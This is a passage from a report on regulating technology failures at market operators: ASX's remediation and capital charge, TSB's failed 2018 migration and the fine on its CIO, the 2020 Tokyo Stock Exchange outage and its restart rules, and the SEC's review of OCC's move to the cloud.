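ASX received about 20 reports a year, and they overwhelmed it. ASIC had directly requested some of them, and the RBA had requested a few. Others were written because ASX relied so heavily on outside expertise. Whitfield and colleagues did not give a number for each group, so it is unclear how much of the burden came from the regulators.

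The reports made many recommendations, which ASX struggled to prioritise and carry out. ASX concentrated on completing them one by one, and the regulators followed up on these repairs instead of considering what kind of operator they wanted ASX to become. The panel thought that some of the work had been "poorly targeted and ill-defined", and that many reviews had checked how a repair was carried out but not whether it worked. One former director described staff as feeling they were in "a perpetual state of siege", which would give them good reason to defend their work and little time to rethink it.

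Poor coordination between ASIC and the RBA may have made this worse. Several people at ASX told the panel that the two still needed to work together better, but the panel said it could not judge whether they had set conflicting expectations.

The number of reports does not prove that reviews caused ASX's problems, since a company that keeps failing will be reviewed more often. Some reviews were also valuable. Accenture's helped stop a system that could not settle the market's trades, and EY's led to a better test of data migration. Both gave ASX specific information it could use in a decision it had not yet made.

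Many of the others covered problems ASX should already have known about. Whitfield and colleagues compared six reviews of ASX incidents published between 2012 and 2025, and found the same kinds of weakness recurring in areas such as testing, incident management and technology governance. A seventh diagnosis would have added little, and the panel tried to avoid repeating the pattern by recommending four broad actions instead of a "laundry list".

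### A wrong announcement and a shallow explanation

A much smaller incident in August 2025, while the inquiry was under way, showed how ASX could fix a visible fault without dealing with its cause. Infomedia, a listed company, announced that the private equity firm TPG Capital Asia had agreed to buy it. At 9.15 a.m., ASX staff mistakenly published the announcement under the name of TPG Telecom, an unrelated listed company.

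ASX noticed the mistake within eight minutes, but its correction at 9.47 a.m. did not explain that the announcement had nothing to do with TPG Telecom. TPG Telecom complained, but ASX still let the company's shares start trading at 10 a.m., and the price fell. ASX then paused trading for 143 minutes and cancelled 1,491 trades worth about A$3.3 million.

ASX told ASIC that the root cause was "human error", reviewed its procedures and training, and introduced templates for corrections. The templates should make future corrections clearer, but they won't stop staff from confusing two companies with similar names. A small team screens about 150,000 announcements a year, largely by hand and under time pressure. Whitfield and colleagues blamed weak controls and a lack of investment in automation, but found that ASX had escalated this incident better than the settlement failure.

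### Independent boards and a joint target

ASX signed a letter of commitments to ASIC on 14 December 2025, the day the panel delivered its interim report. The first commitment was to make the boards of the clearing and settlement companies more independent. Three of the seven directors on those boards had also sat on the board of the parent company, ASX Limited.

A cost-cutting programme called Project Align showed why this mattered. The parent company's board had received regular updates since December 2024, but the clearing and settlement directors did not receive the detailed plan until 7 May 2025, five days before ASX began consulting staff about redundancies. The directors challenged the plan the next day. A day later, managers responded with signed statements that the cuts would leave enough resources to run the markets and the clearing and settlement companies, and the consultation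 began on schedule.

In February 2026 the three directors who also served on the parent's board resigned from the clearing and settlement boards. These boards now meet before the parent's board, and ASX began recruiting a managing director for clearing and settlement. But the companies still depended on the wider group for staff, software and money. The panel had considered separating them completely from ASX, but decided this would be too disruptive while ASX had so much else to repair.

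The panel also recommended that ASIC and the RBA form a joint supervisory team and agree with ASX on a target end-state, a description of the operator ASX should become. By late February the regulators had formed a joint working group, which was less than the panel had recommended. They were deciding which outstanding demands they could combine or drop, and ASIC was reconsidering whether the experts already appointed were still suitable.

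ASX had to redesign Accelerate, its improvement programme, and agree the new version with both regulators by 30 June 2026, according to FTF News' *A Tough Rebuke Spurs a Reset for ASX*. The panel urged ASX to adopt the practices in CPS 230, an Australian operational risk standard for financial institutions. ASX also arranged for an outside firm to check the programme's results. ASX had already had too many reviews, but this time the regulators were to agree the scope in advance.

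### How the capital charge works

By 30 June 2027, ASX must have A$150 million more in net tangible assets than it had at the end of 2025. Net tangible assets are what a company owns, minus its debts and intangible items such as software. ASX keeps the money as a larger cushion against losses, but cannot distribute it to shareholders until ASIC agrees. To build up this amount, ASX lowered its dividend target from 80–90% of underlying profit to 75–85% and offered shareholders new shares at a discount in place of cash dividends.

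If shareholders could expect to earn 10% elsewhere and ASX earns 4% on the extra capital, the capital charge costs them about A$9 million a year. The court's penalty for the misleading CHESS announcement was larger, at A$20.5 million. ASX could not reduce that penalty by improving its systems, but it can end the capital charge by meeting milestones in the Accelerate programme. The charge also affects the people who benefited from low spending, and ASIC did not have to prove a breach in court.

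The weakness of the charge is that it gives ASX an incentive to complete the milestones in the easiest way. Vocalink's business teams narrowed their milestones and then reported them as complete. Whitfield and colleagues warned ASX and the regulators not to measure success by counting finished activities. The charge will work only if ASIC is willing to keep it in place when ASX has completed every milestone but still cannot recover from a failure in time.

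### Ratings after the inquiry and the supervisors' own skills

The RBA's operational risk rating for the share clearing and settlement companies is now back where it was before the failure:

| Assessment | Operational risk rating |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Partly observed |
| March 2025 | Not observed |
| September 2025 | Not observed |
| September 2026 | Partly observed |

ASX earned the upgrade by strengthening the staffing and fallback arrangements for CHESS, the two things the RBA had told it to fix in March 2025. The RBA said the upgrade did not indicate a broader improvement in how ASX managed operational risk. One or more of ASX's four clearing and settlement companies still only partly observed the standards on governance, overall risk management and credit risk. The RBA's specific demands had produced results within 18 months, but ASX's broader transformation was still largely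 a plan.

The RBA's own payment settlement system has similar ratings. In June 2026 the RBA's *Assessment of the Reserve Bank Information and Transfer System* lowered the system's governance rating to "partly observed" and left its ratings for risk management and operational risk at the same level. The RBA attributed the downgrade to slow progress on planned improvements, not to a deterioration. One part of the RBA assessed a system that the RBA runs, so the result suggests that the RBA does not give low ratings only to other organisations.

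Regulators also need technical knowledge to judge whether ASX has really improved. In April 2024 the parliamentary committee that investigated the first CHESS replacement recommended that ASIC, the RBA and the Treasury improve their skills, experience and processes for overseeing technology, including at the most senior levels. It also recommended regular joint assessments by ASIC and the RBA. Interviewees in the later inquiry into ASX raised concerns about the regulators' capability and capacity, though those who worked for ASX had an interest in criticising its regulators.

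ASIC has since created a dedicated team to oversee the commitments and promised long-term investment in its supervision of ASX. Whitfield and colleagues listed governance, risk management and remediation as the areas of expertise under this promise. They did not mention technology, although the settlement failure had come from a faulty calculation in software that few people understood.

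## TSB's 2018 migration: a go-live decision and a fine for one executive

TSB is a British retail bank, not an exchange or clearing house, but its failed move to a new computer platform in April 2018 left an unusually full public record. The migration is also one of the few cases in which a regulator held an individual responsible. TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had to pay a fine of £81,620, whereas ASIC sued ASX but not the leaders who had approved its misleading announcement.

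The record includes notices on the bank and on Abarca from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It also includes a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) notice on the bank and an independent review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May and published in November 2019.

### Why TSB moved everything at once

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but ran on Lloyds' computers, under a contract that could last until 2024. TSB could leave the contract early by having another supplier run a copy of the Lloyds platform, or by moving to a different platform. Outside assessors recommended the copy, and the board agreed. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, expecting to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform, Proteo.

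Sabadell had already moved seven banks to Proteo, but TSB needed a British version with 221 applications, only 69 of which existed in Proteo. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run it with 85 subcontractors. SABIS had never managed so many British subcontractors, and TSB never formally assessed whether SABIS could. Slaughter and May found that TSB would have examined an outside supplier differently, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*.

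TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and planned to transfer nearly everything else in one weekend. It had some good reasons, since a gradual move between platforms run by different companies would have been difficult and expensive, and customers might not have been able to see all their accounts in one place. But Slaughter and May concluded that TSB had not thought enough about the risks of a single move, Tech Monitor reported. The greatest risk was that TSB could not go back, because it would lose the use of the Lloyds platform almost immediately. ASX, by contrast, could have returned to the old CHESS on the first Monday after its 2026 launch.

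### A plan drawn backwards from its date

Sabadell wanted the migration finished by the end of 2017, so TSB planned from "right to left". It chose 5 November 2017 as the date and fitted the work into the time available. Planning from left to right means estimating the tasks first and setting the date from those estimates.

In September 2017 TSB's managers told the board that they would miss the November date. They acknowledged that the date had been "based on very little information" and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly. They wanted to change the date only once and to be confident in the new one. Nine days later, almost a month before the board approved a new plan, TSB announced that it was aiming for the first quarter of 2018.

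The new plan was optimistic about user acceptance testing, in which bank staff check that the functions meet their needs. A consultancy had projected from five months of results that, even if testing sped up, TSB would need another 33 weeks, or 23 if it cut the number of tests to 38,848. TSB planned to complete 39,278 tests, nearly all in the 15 weeks or so after that projection.

| Test | First plan | Second plan | Outcome |
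|---|---|---|---|
| User acceptance | March 2017 | December 2017 | Ended in April 2018, with some functions postponed |
| Speed, load and recovery | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests by March 2018 | Ended on 17 April 2018, the day before the board's decision |
| Trial data transfers | August 2017 | January 2018 | No clean run before the dress rehearsals |
| Repeat of earlier tests on the finished system | Not planned | January 2018 | No separate phase |

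TSB had also meant to run fewer tests in parallel, because a change made during one test can invalidate the results of another, but it dropped that principle as time ran out.

TSB said throughout that it would not migrate until it was ready, and the PRA accepted that this was its view. But pressure to proceed was growing. Sabadell told investors in February 2018 that the migration would take place on 21 April. TSB had also learned that it had to migrate by June to keep using its own risk ratings to calculate how much capital it needed. The June deadline gave TSB a regulatory reason to hurry while the PRA was warning it not to cut corners.

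### The load test at one data centre

The new platform served customers from two data centres at the same time. A load balancer sent each customer to one centre, which had to handle the rest of the session. After the launch, some requests went to the other centre, which had no record of the login, and customers saw messages such as "your session has expired".

Even a small routing error can disrupt many sessions. If one request in ten goes to the wrong centre, a customer who makes ten requests has about a 65% chance of at least one failure. The error never appears when only one centre is running, because there is no wrong centre.

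TSB had planned to load-test its online services with both data centres running, and its testing forum confirmed this on 28 February 2018. But TSB had no separate copy of the live system, so the test would have shut down cash machines for three to four hours. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reported that SABIS recommended testing only one centre to avoid this, and TSB agreed.

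TSB's technology staff reasoned that if one data centre could carry the load, two would carry it easily. That reasoning is sound for capacity, but it assumes that both centres are configured correctly and that customers are divided correctly between them. Digital Asset left a similar gap when it tested its CHESS software without the ledger.

Nobody documented the decision or took it back to the testing forum. Executives received a two-page summary of the test results at 5.19 p.m. on the day before the board met. The full 65-page report mentioned that the tests had used half the installed capacity, but presented this as a reason to expect better performance in live use. The PRA said that TSB had lost a chance to find some of the faults, but did not claim that the full test would have prevented the failure.

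### What the board heard about SABIS

On 10 April the board decided to give up its right to a copy of the Lloyds platform. At that point none of TSB's executives had completed the statements of readiness that the board needed for its final decision. By the meeting on 18 April, eight of the twelve statements were complete. The directors had a 972-page memo recommending the migration, but eight essential functions still needed to pass their tests or have a workaround.

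The risk function had stopped its oversight work on 8 April because executives did not want new demands to distract staff. It supported the migration but noted "only a few gaps" in its coverage of testing. Those gaps included the load tests. The PRA found no sign that the board had specifically discussed what this meant.

SABIS gave its own assurance in a letter of 5 April, after TSB had asked for "comfort" about the platform. SABIS admitted that some tests were unfinished but said it felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. It had asked its four critical subcontractors for confirmations only the day before. Three had replied by the time of the letter, and the fourth replied on 10 April. All but one of the confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests.

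The letter did not appear in the board's papers. The directors relied on one paragraph in Abarca's statement of 17 April, which said that SABIS was prepared and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in 2015. That was a good reason for someone else to check his judgement, though the PRA did not list it among his failings.

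A supplier's statement is useful evidence when it contains facts that someone can check, such as the date of a test, the load and the number of failures. SABIS mainly offered predictions, as Digital Asset's chief executive did when he gave ASX a verbal commitment. An operator that relies on a developer's assurances about an AI model needs the same factual detail.

### Eight months of disruption and £48.65 million in fines

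TSB transferred the account data successfully over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, but customers soon had trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking. Many went to branches instead, but all 550 branches had technology problems too. According to the Bank of England, the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve, although some online problems eased within three days.

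TSB had held three crisis exercises, the last a month earlier. They involved TSB's executives but not the SABIS staff who would have to repair the system, and they assumed a recovery within days. TSB had intended to include SABIS in the last exercise, but decided that SABIS should use the time for other preparations. The rules on impact tolerances did not yet exist, but TSB had judged that an interruption to SABIS's services of more than 24 hours would seriously harm the business.

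TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Fitzsimons (2022), in *TSB hit with £48m fine over historic IT fiasco*. The total cost, including fraud losses and other expenses, was £330 million, as Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, reported. The Bank of England announced the regulators' fines in December 2022:

| | FCA | PRA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
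| Before the settlement discount | £42.5 million | £27 million | £69.5 million |
| After a 30% discount | £29.75 million | £18.9 million | £48.65 million |

The fines came to about 15% of what the failure had already cost TSB, so they probably added only modestly to its incentive to avoid another.

The PRA relied on broad rules that require a bank to act with due skill, care and diligence and to organise its affairs responsibly and effectively. It had no specific direction to enforce, whereas the Bank had one in the Vocalink case. A detailed record of TSB's planning, testing and supervision of SABIS made it possible to rely on the broad rules. TSB settled, so no tribunal tested how far those rules reach.

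### Why Abarca was personally liable

The PRA could fine Abarca because of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016. Under it, banks record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. TSB recorded Abarca as responsible for its relationship with SABIS and for meeting the PRA's outsourcing rules in that relationship. Those rules required TSB to make sure SABIS could do the work, to assess its performance and to supervise it.

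Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 then required Abarca to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that his part of the business complied. The Bank of England found that he had failed to do so in three ways:

- He did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity, even after the services that moved early had suffered outages and slow recoveries.
- He did not obtain enough assurance that SABIS and its critical subcontractors had finished their preparations, or that SABIS was managing those subcontractors properly.
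- He did not give enough thought to whether he should investigate further before telling the board that it could rely on SABIS.

Abarca had time to ask for an updated letter before the board met on 18 April, or for further confirmation from the subcontractors once they had finished their outstanding tests. The PRA rejected reliance on the subcontractors' contracts, because a contract that meets the rules doesn't show that the work is done. The law firm Freshfields interpreted the PRA's decision to mean that Abarca should have actively challenged SABIS.

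The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or had broken the rule deliberately or recklessly. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of £777,356.86, which gave £116,600, then reduced it by 30% because he settled. The final fine of £81,620 was about a tenth of his annual income and came almost five years after the migration.

O'Connor called the case a relatively rare action against an individual under the regime. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that the PRA had criticised Abarca's own conduct, which left open whether a senior manager might be liable for the failings of staff. The threat of a personal fine could lead executives to collect more letters from suppliers to protect themselves. But having a letter did not protect Abarca, which gives executives a reason to check what the letters contain.

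### TSB's dispute with its reviewers

TSB published Slaughter and May's report but disagreed with parts of it. TSB (2019) argued that a key cause was that two data centres meant to be identical had inconsistent settings, and that the report did not fully reflect what other investigations had found. The board also said the evidence it saw had indicated that TSB was ready. It cited nine successful rehearsals and early moves, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers.

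Slaughter and May thought the problems went well beyond the settings. It concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. According to Credit Strategy, the firm found that the board had asked some pertinent questions but missed certain "common sense challenges".

The two sides also disagreed about the number of defects. The news article *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* gave a figure of more than 2,000 at launch, when the board had heard of only about 800. Slaughter and May accused TSB of leaving major categories of defects out of its count.

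Computer Weekly reported that the reviewers found the board had not taken independent advice on the project as a whole or appointed advisers with a suitable mandate. Consultants did write more than 40 reports, and independent advisers helped the board for much of the project, but a review of one part of a project cannot show that the whole system is ready. IBM, which TSB brought in after the failure, saw no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live.

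TSB's defence is strongest on the load test, because the directors could not question a decision nobody had reported to them. Williams (2019), in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reported that the review also blamed the bank's technology chief for failing to alert management to problems. The defence is weaker on the timetable, because the directors knew that TSB had departed from its own testing principles and that the executives' statements were late. The PRA later reached a similar view of the planning.

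### What the PRA knew before the migration

The PRA had been warning TSB for 16 months:

| Date | The PRA's message to TSB |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Running tests in parallel carried risks that TSB had to control |
| July 2017 | A growing backlog could put pressure on TSB "to cut corners" |
| 8 March 2018 | Further delays, failed tests or cuts in scope would increase its concern |
| 4 April 2018 | Would TSB stop if many problems remained? |
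| 13 April 2018 | If TSB went ahead, it should explain which risks it had accepted and why |

By mid-April, testing had slipped again and TSB had postponed more functions, so two of the PRA's three March warning signs had appeared. The PRA also knew that TSB had skipped the separate phase for repeating earlier tests. Nothing in its account suggests that it knew about the load test at one data centre.

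TSB needed approval from its own board and Sabadell's to migrate, but no regulator had a vote. The PRA could probably have stopped the migration, because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows it to impose requirements on a bank to advance its objectives, including the bank's safety and soundness. TSB could have challenged such a requirement before a tribunal.

A delay would also have had drawbacks. The PRA thought that if TSB missed both its April date and its reserve date in May, it would have to wait until at least August, with staff already under pressure. A regulator that orders a delay may also have to decide when the system is ready.

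An earlier intervention would have left TSB with more options. On 12 April, TSB gave up its right to abandon the new platform and move to a copy of the Lloyds one. The PRA asked for an explanation of the risks the next day.

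## The Tokyo Stock Exchange outage of 2020: a backup that did not take over

On 1 October 2020, one of two storage devices in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's trading system broke down and the other did not take over. The market, the world's third largest, with about 3,700 listed companies according to The Japan Times (2021), stayed closed all day. Unlike TSB, which never tested its online services with both data centres running, the exchange had tested the switch between the devices before it launched a new version of the system in November 2019. However, the test used a different kind of failure from the one that occurred.

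### From a memory fault to a closed market

Fujitsu built and maintains arrowhead, the exchange's trading system. Several hundred servers match orders in their own memory, but they also need files about securities and users, which arrowhead keeps on a shared storage device. A second device stands by, and the exchange required it to take over within 30 seconds of a failure.

The timeline combines Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Report on the Cash Equity Trading System Failure on Oct. 1* (2020) with the *Investigation Report* (2020) from its parent company, Japan Exchange Group. For the second report, a committee of four of the parent company's outside directors examined the failure.

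| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 a.m. | A memory card fails in the first storage device, and the second does not take over |
| 7.10 a.m. | Staff find that some control screens do not work, and contact Fujitsu |
| 8.00 a.m. | The exchange starts accepting orders as usual |
| 8.16 to 8.42 a.m. | Four attempts to force the switch fail |
| 8.36 a.m. | The exchange announces that trading will not open at 9 a.m. |
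| 8.54 a.m. | Staff cut the network connection to brokers |
| 9.00 a.m. | The servers begin matching the orders they already hold |
| 9.11 a.m. | The exchange declares the resulting trades invalid |
| 9.26 a.m. | Engineers force the switch, and all functions return |
| 11.45 a.m. | The exchange closes the market for the day |

The memory card was within its service life, and Fujitsu thought it unlikely that the card came from a faulty batch. Parts like this fail from time to time, which is why the exchange had a second device. The manual switch took so long because the exchange and Fujitsu had written their procedures assuming that the automatic switch would work.

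### A setting that changed its meaning

The storage devices check each other every half second by exchanging "heartbeat" messages. If one device's heartbeats stop, the other waits 15 seconds and takes over. A device that detects its own failure can also send a "panic" message, so that the other can take over immediately.

A setting called "On Panic" turned the immediate takeover on (True) or off (False). The exchange set it to False, with the understanding that the 15-second takeover would still work and would meet the 30-second requirement.

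This was correct for the devices in the first version of arrowhead, launched in 2010. While that version was in use, the manufacturer that supplied Fujitsu changed the product so that, under the False setting, a panic message that arrived before the heartbeats stopped also cancelled the 15-second takeover. The manufacturer also changed the default from False to True, expecting ordinary users to choose True. The manufacturer's specification document recorded the new default but not the new meaning of False, and Fujitsu's manual left out the new meaning too.

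With the setting at False, the old and new products behaved as follows:

| Failure | What the second device receives | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: engineers cut the connection | Heartbeats stop | Takes over after 15 seconds | Takes over after 15 seconds |
| 1 October 2020: memory fails | A panic message, then heartbeats stop | Takes over after 15 seconds | Does not take over |

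The exchange and Fujitsu had run only the first kind of test. They concentrated on whether arrowhead would keep working after a switch, because they thought Fujitsu's product staff had already checked the switch itself. The product staff had tested the True setting on real equipment but checked the False setting only on paper, assuming that the manufacturer had tested every setting. Fujitsu's engineers on the arrowhead project had discussed the settings with the product staff but not passed on the exchange's requirements.

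Fujitsu received a revised manual in November 2019, the month the third version of arrowhead went live and eleven months before the failure. The committee thought a detailed reading would have revealed the error.

The fault had probably been present for five years, because the manual was already wrong when the exchange developed the second version of arrowhead, launched in 2015. Keeping the setting probably seemed cautious because it had caused no trouble for years, but that showed only that this particular failure had not happened.

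An operator takes a similar risk if it keeps its instructions and settings when a developer replaces an AI model. The storage manufacturer could have described its change in one sentence, but an AI developer may not know every way a new model behaves differently. The operator therefore has more reason to repeat its own tests, including tests of the failures it most needs to survive.

### Why a working system stayed shut

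The exchange had a working system again 26 minutes after the normal opening time, but it could not simply open the market because of how it had stopped trading.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange had three ways to halt trading, one of them meant for use if the other two failed. All three depended on the broken storage device. Staff therefore disconnected the brokers from the network, but this did not stop the servers inside arrowhead, the exchange's trading system, from matching the orders they had received since 8 a.m.

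If the exchange had reconnected the brokers, arrowhead would have sent them notices of trades that the exchange had already declared invalid. Those trades had also moved the prices from which the market would restart.

A reboot would have erased the orders and trades, but brokers' systems would still have listed the erased orders as "sent". Many of those systems could resend an order without special handling only after the exchange reported the order as expired, and a reboot would not have produced those reports.

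The exchange asked brokers and their software suppliers whether they could cope with a reboot. The firms that could resend their orders were all foreign and handled only about 38% of trading by value. The online brokers it asked said they could not, so reopening after a reboot would have shut out most private investors. A company that supplied software to many small and medium-sized brokers had never tested this and did not know whether its software could cope. The exchange had never practised reopening after a reboot, even on a test system.

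The exchange's contingency plan had a 50% threshold for deciding whether to halt trading, based on brokers' share of trading value, but no separate standard for reopening. The exchange applied the same threshold and kept the market closed. The committee considered this reasonable, and prices could well have been unreliable with so few investors able to take part. Still, an exchange can clear its order book and reopen the same day. London in 2011 and New York in 2015 both did so within hours, according to a list of earlier failures in Tokyo Stock Exchange (2020).

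The exchange had no agreed rules for when to refuse orders, whether brokers had to resend erased ones, or how many brokers had to be ready before trading could resume. An earlier failure had made it harder to decide when to refuse orders. In 2012 another incomplete switch to backup equipment halted trading in 241 securities, and the exchange refused orders during the halt. Brokers asked it to accept them in future, and it made this its usual policy. In 2020 it therefore accepted orders even though the storage device had failed almost an hour earlier. The committee thought that refusing them would probably have reduced the damage, but did not blame the exchange for a decision it made before it understood the fault.

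### A binding order without a fine

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises the exchange, demanded a report on the day after the outage and carried out inspections. On 30 November it issued business improvement orders, which are binding instructions to correct specified weaknesses. According to Japan Exchange Group's *Business Improvement Orders on System Failure and Clarification of Locus of Responsibility* (2020), the exchange had to:

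- recheck its device settings and improve how it and Fujitsu confirmed changes to products
- create a way to halt trading without the failed device, and look for similar dependencies elsewhere
- write rules for refusing orders and reopening the market, then practise them with brokers
- review its policy, summed up in the slogan "Never Stop", so that it also prepared for recovery
- establish who was responsible, and report regularly on its progress.

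A second order required the parent company to extend the checks, drills and restart rules to its other exchanges. Taro Aso, the minister responsible, explained the reasoning in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by ASO Taro* (2020). He said that hardware can be expected to break, so an exchange has to decide in advance what to do with orders it has already received.

Neither order included a fine, but the exchange's president, Koichiro Miyahara, resigned the same day. The parent's chief executive, Akira Kiyota, took over his post (Reuters, *Tokyo Stock Exchange CEO to quit over system failure*, 2020). Kiyota lost half his pay for four months, and two other executives took smaller cuts. All this happened within 60 days of the outage, whereas the PRA fined TSB's Carlos Abarca almost five years after the bank's migration. But because the committee had found the main decisions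 on the day reasonable, other executives can learn less about what to do differently from Miyahara's resignation than from the PRA's detailed findings about Abarca.

Fujitsu acknowledged to the committee that it had not tested the exchange's setting on real equipment. The committee said that Fujitsu "bears a heavy responsibility", and assigned the exchange a smaller share of the blame for not insisting on such a test. This division of blame should be treated with some caution, because the committee relied on the exchange and its parent for its account of events, and one of its members chaired NEC, a competitor of Fujitsu. In its order, the FSA said that both the exchange and Fujitsu had misunderstood the setting. But the order bound only the exchange, which had to ask Fujitsu to review its own checks.

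It is hard to tell how much difference the FSA's order made, because it required much the same things the exchange had already planned. The exchange had corrected the setting by 5 October. On 19 October it published a plan that included introducing a new way to halt trading by the end of November, setting rules for restarting trading by about the end of March, and holding regular drills. The order turned these promises into obligations, extended them to other exchanges and required progress reports. The FSA's early demand for an explanation may also have influenced the plan.

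The FSA's order named repairs that an inspector could check, such as a halt function that works without the storage device. A fine would have punished the exchange without specifying any repair. The order also demanded accountability, which had consequences for individuals even though the exchange was not fined.

### New rules for reopening

A council of brokers, investors, and data and software suppliers worked out the restart rules with the exchange while the FSA observed. The rules took effect on 26 April 2021. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Trading resumption through a system reboot* sets out the main ones:

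- A reboot cancels the orders that the exchange holds. Brokers must normally send them again, unless they have agreed otherwise with a customer.
- Trades that arrowhead processed normally and reported to brokers before the failure generally remain valid.
- Trading restarts from that morning's base price, even if the price has since moved.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange can reopen without every broker. In a draft of its revised contingency plan, it kept the 50% test as a general guide and promised brokers at least 15 minutes to send orders, followed by at least 15 minutes of trading.

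A reboot still has side effects, because it erases the record of which shares have fallen far enough to trigger limits on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares. For example, if a share starts the day at ¥100, a fall to ¥90 triggers the limits. If the share has fallen to ¥88 when the system reboots, the system then rejects any short sale at ¥90 or below, including some it would have accepted before the failure.

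Brokers also wanted a reboot to be a last resort and worried that the exchange might order one before it knew the cause of a failure, according to Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Specialist Working Group for Recurrence Prevention Measures Summary of 5th Meeting* (2021). They pointed out that the rules would take effect before firms had finished adapting and testing their systems. Some members of the main council doubted that a 15-minute session could produce fair prices, according to Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures Summary of 3rd Meeting* (2021). One member warned that firms drill often when rules are new, but that the procedures could become "a mere shell" as staff change.

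The FSB (2024), an international body that monitors the financial system, lists similar good practices for exchanges. They include publishing an outage plan, telling everyone at the same time about the status of their orders, and giving adequate notice before trading resumes.

### The latest time to reboot

Even with agreed rules, the exchange needs enough time to restart. In its plan for improving the market, *現物市場の機能強化に向けたアクション・プログラム* (2021), Tokyo Stock Exchange said that arrowhead took about three hours to shut down, restart and become ready for orders. Trading then ended at 3 p.m. If the exchange had started a reboot at 11.45 a.m. on 1 October, when it announced its decision, it could have accepted orders from about 2.45 p.m. This would have left about 15 minutes before the close, roughly half the minimum that the later rules require. The consultation with brokers had used up most of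 the time in which a restart was possible.

The exchange planned to halve the restart time and extend the trading day by 30 minutes. It had first considered longer hours because of the outage, and it also wanted to compete better with foreign markets. It rejected an extension of several hours, which would have disrupted the daily valuation of investment funds.

Both changes came with the fourth version of arrowhead in November 2024. Fujitsu and the exchange announced that this version keeps three copies of trading data in memory, can switch servers within seconds and recovers faster from a reboot, but they did not give a measured restart time. They also set up a joint team to deal with failures.

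| | October 2020 | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Market closes | 3 p.m. | 3.30 p.m. |
| Time from reboot to accepting orders | About 3 hours | About 1½ hours, as planned |
| Minimum time for orders and trading | No rule; 30 minutes assumed here | 30 minutes |
| Latest time to start a reboot | About 11.30 a.m. | About 1.30 p.m. |

The exchange therefore has about two more hours to find a fault, consult brokers and decide, if the new system restarts as fast as planned and brokers can keep up. A failure at 2 p.m. that required a reboot would still end trading for the day.

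## United States: approval before a change and penalties after a failure

In the United States, the SEC examines many changes before they happen, whereas Japan's financial regulator ordered repairs after the Tokyo exchange had failed. The SEC uses one procedure for changes that affect a clearing house's risks and another for changes to an exchange's rules. It also enforces Regulation SCI, which sets reliability standards for market systems, and fines companies that break it.

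### A clearing house asks to move to the cloud

The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) is the only clearing house for options listed on US stock exchanges. Its core system, ENCORE, dates from 2000 and runs in OCC's own data centres in Texas and Illinois. In October 2021 OCC proposed moving the system's work to a public cloud, on computers rented from an outside company. It was the first systemically important US market utility to request approval to clear in the cloud, according to OCC's *Proposed Path to Cloud Adoption* (2022).

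The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 obliges such a clearing house to give its regulator advance notice of any change that could materially affect the risks it presents. The clearing house may go ahead if the regulator does not object in time. The SEC has 60 days, or 120 if the change is novel or complex, but it can restart the count by asking for more information. It did so twice, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Options Clearing Corporation; Notice of Filing of Partial Amendments* (2022):

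| Start of the count | End of the 120 days | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2021, OCC's filing | 5 February 2022 | Asked for more information on 27 January |
| 3 March 2022, OCC's first reply | 1 July 2022 | Asked again on 14 June |
| 22 June 2022, OCC's second reply | 20 October 2022 | Gave notice of no objection on 20 October |

The review took 377 days, and OCC needed only 43 of them to answer the two requests. A legal deadline that the regulator can restart does little to speed up the review, but it allows the regulator to get the facts before deciding.

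OCC was still negotiating with the cloud company during the SEC's review. It amended its filing four times, mostly to replace or add parts of the contract, so the SEC could see the revised terms before it decided. OCC also submitted a timetable for the move. The contract is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SEC's questions improved it. No member of the public commented on the filing.

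### Exit and fallback

OCC planned to run its systems in two cloud regions, each with three separate zones. One region would do the work while the other stood by with the same incoming data. OCC would also keep a data centre of its own. The SEC described these arrangements for the main risks:

| Risk | OCC's arrangement |
|---|---|
| One cloud region fails | The second region takes over |
| Both regions fail | OCC's own data centre takes over |
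| The cloud company ends the contract | It needs good cause or must give OCC enough notice to move; OCC's data centre can run clearing until another supplier is ready |
| OCC needs more computing power on a busy day | The contract covers at least OCC's existing capacity, with more on demand |
| The cloud company's tests are unreliable | It must give OCC its test plans, cases and results, with evidence that OCC can audit |
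| An outsider gains access to data | OCC encrypts the data and owns the keys |

OCC told the SEC in March 2022 that its data centre could run the core applications independently after a break with the supplier. TSB had no such protection when it moved to Proteo. The duty to supply test evidence is also much stronger than the letter of comfort TSB accepted from SABIS.

OCC's own data centre mainly protects against losing access to the cloud. The data centre receives data copied from the main cloud region, so corrupt records could spread there too.

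The Act sets no standard for reviewing an advance notice, so the SEC judged OCC's notice against the Act's aims, such as sound risk management and financial stability, and against its own rule that a clearing house's systems must be secure, resilient and reliable and have enough capacity. It concluded that the cloud with a physical backup would be more secure and resilient than the two existing data centres. The SEC based this conclusion on the design, as OCC had not yet shown that it could clear a day's trades in the cloud.

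The SEC's decision also applied only to OCC. The SEC could influence the cloud company through OCC's contract, whereas some other countries' regulators can oversee such suppliers directly.

### Four years after the approval
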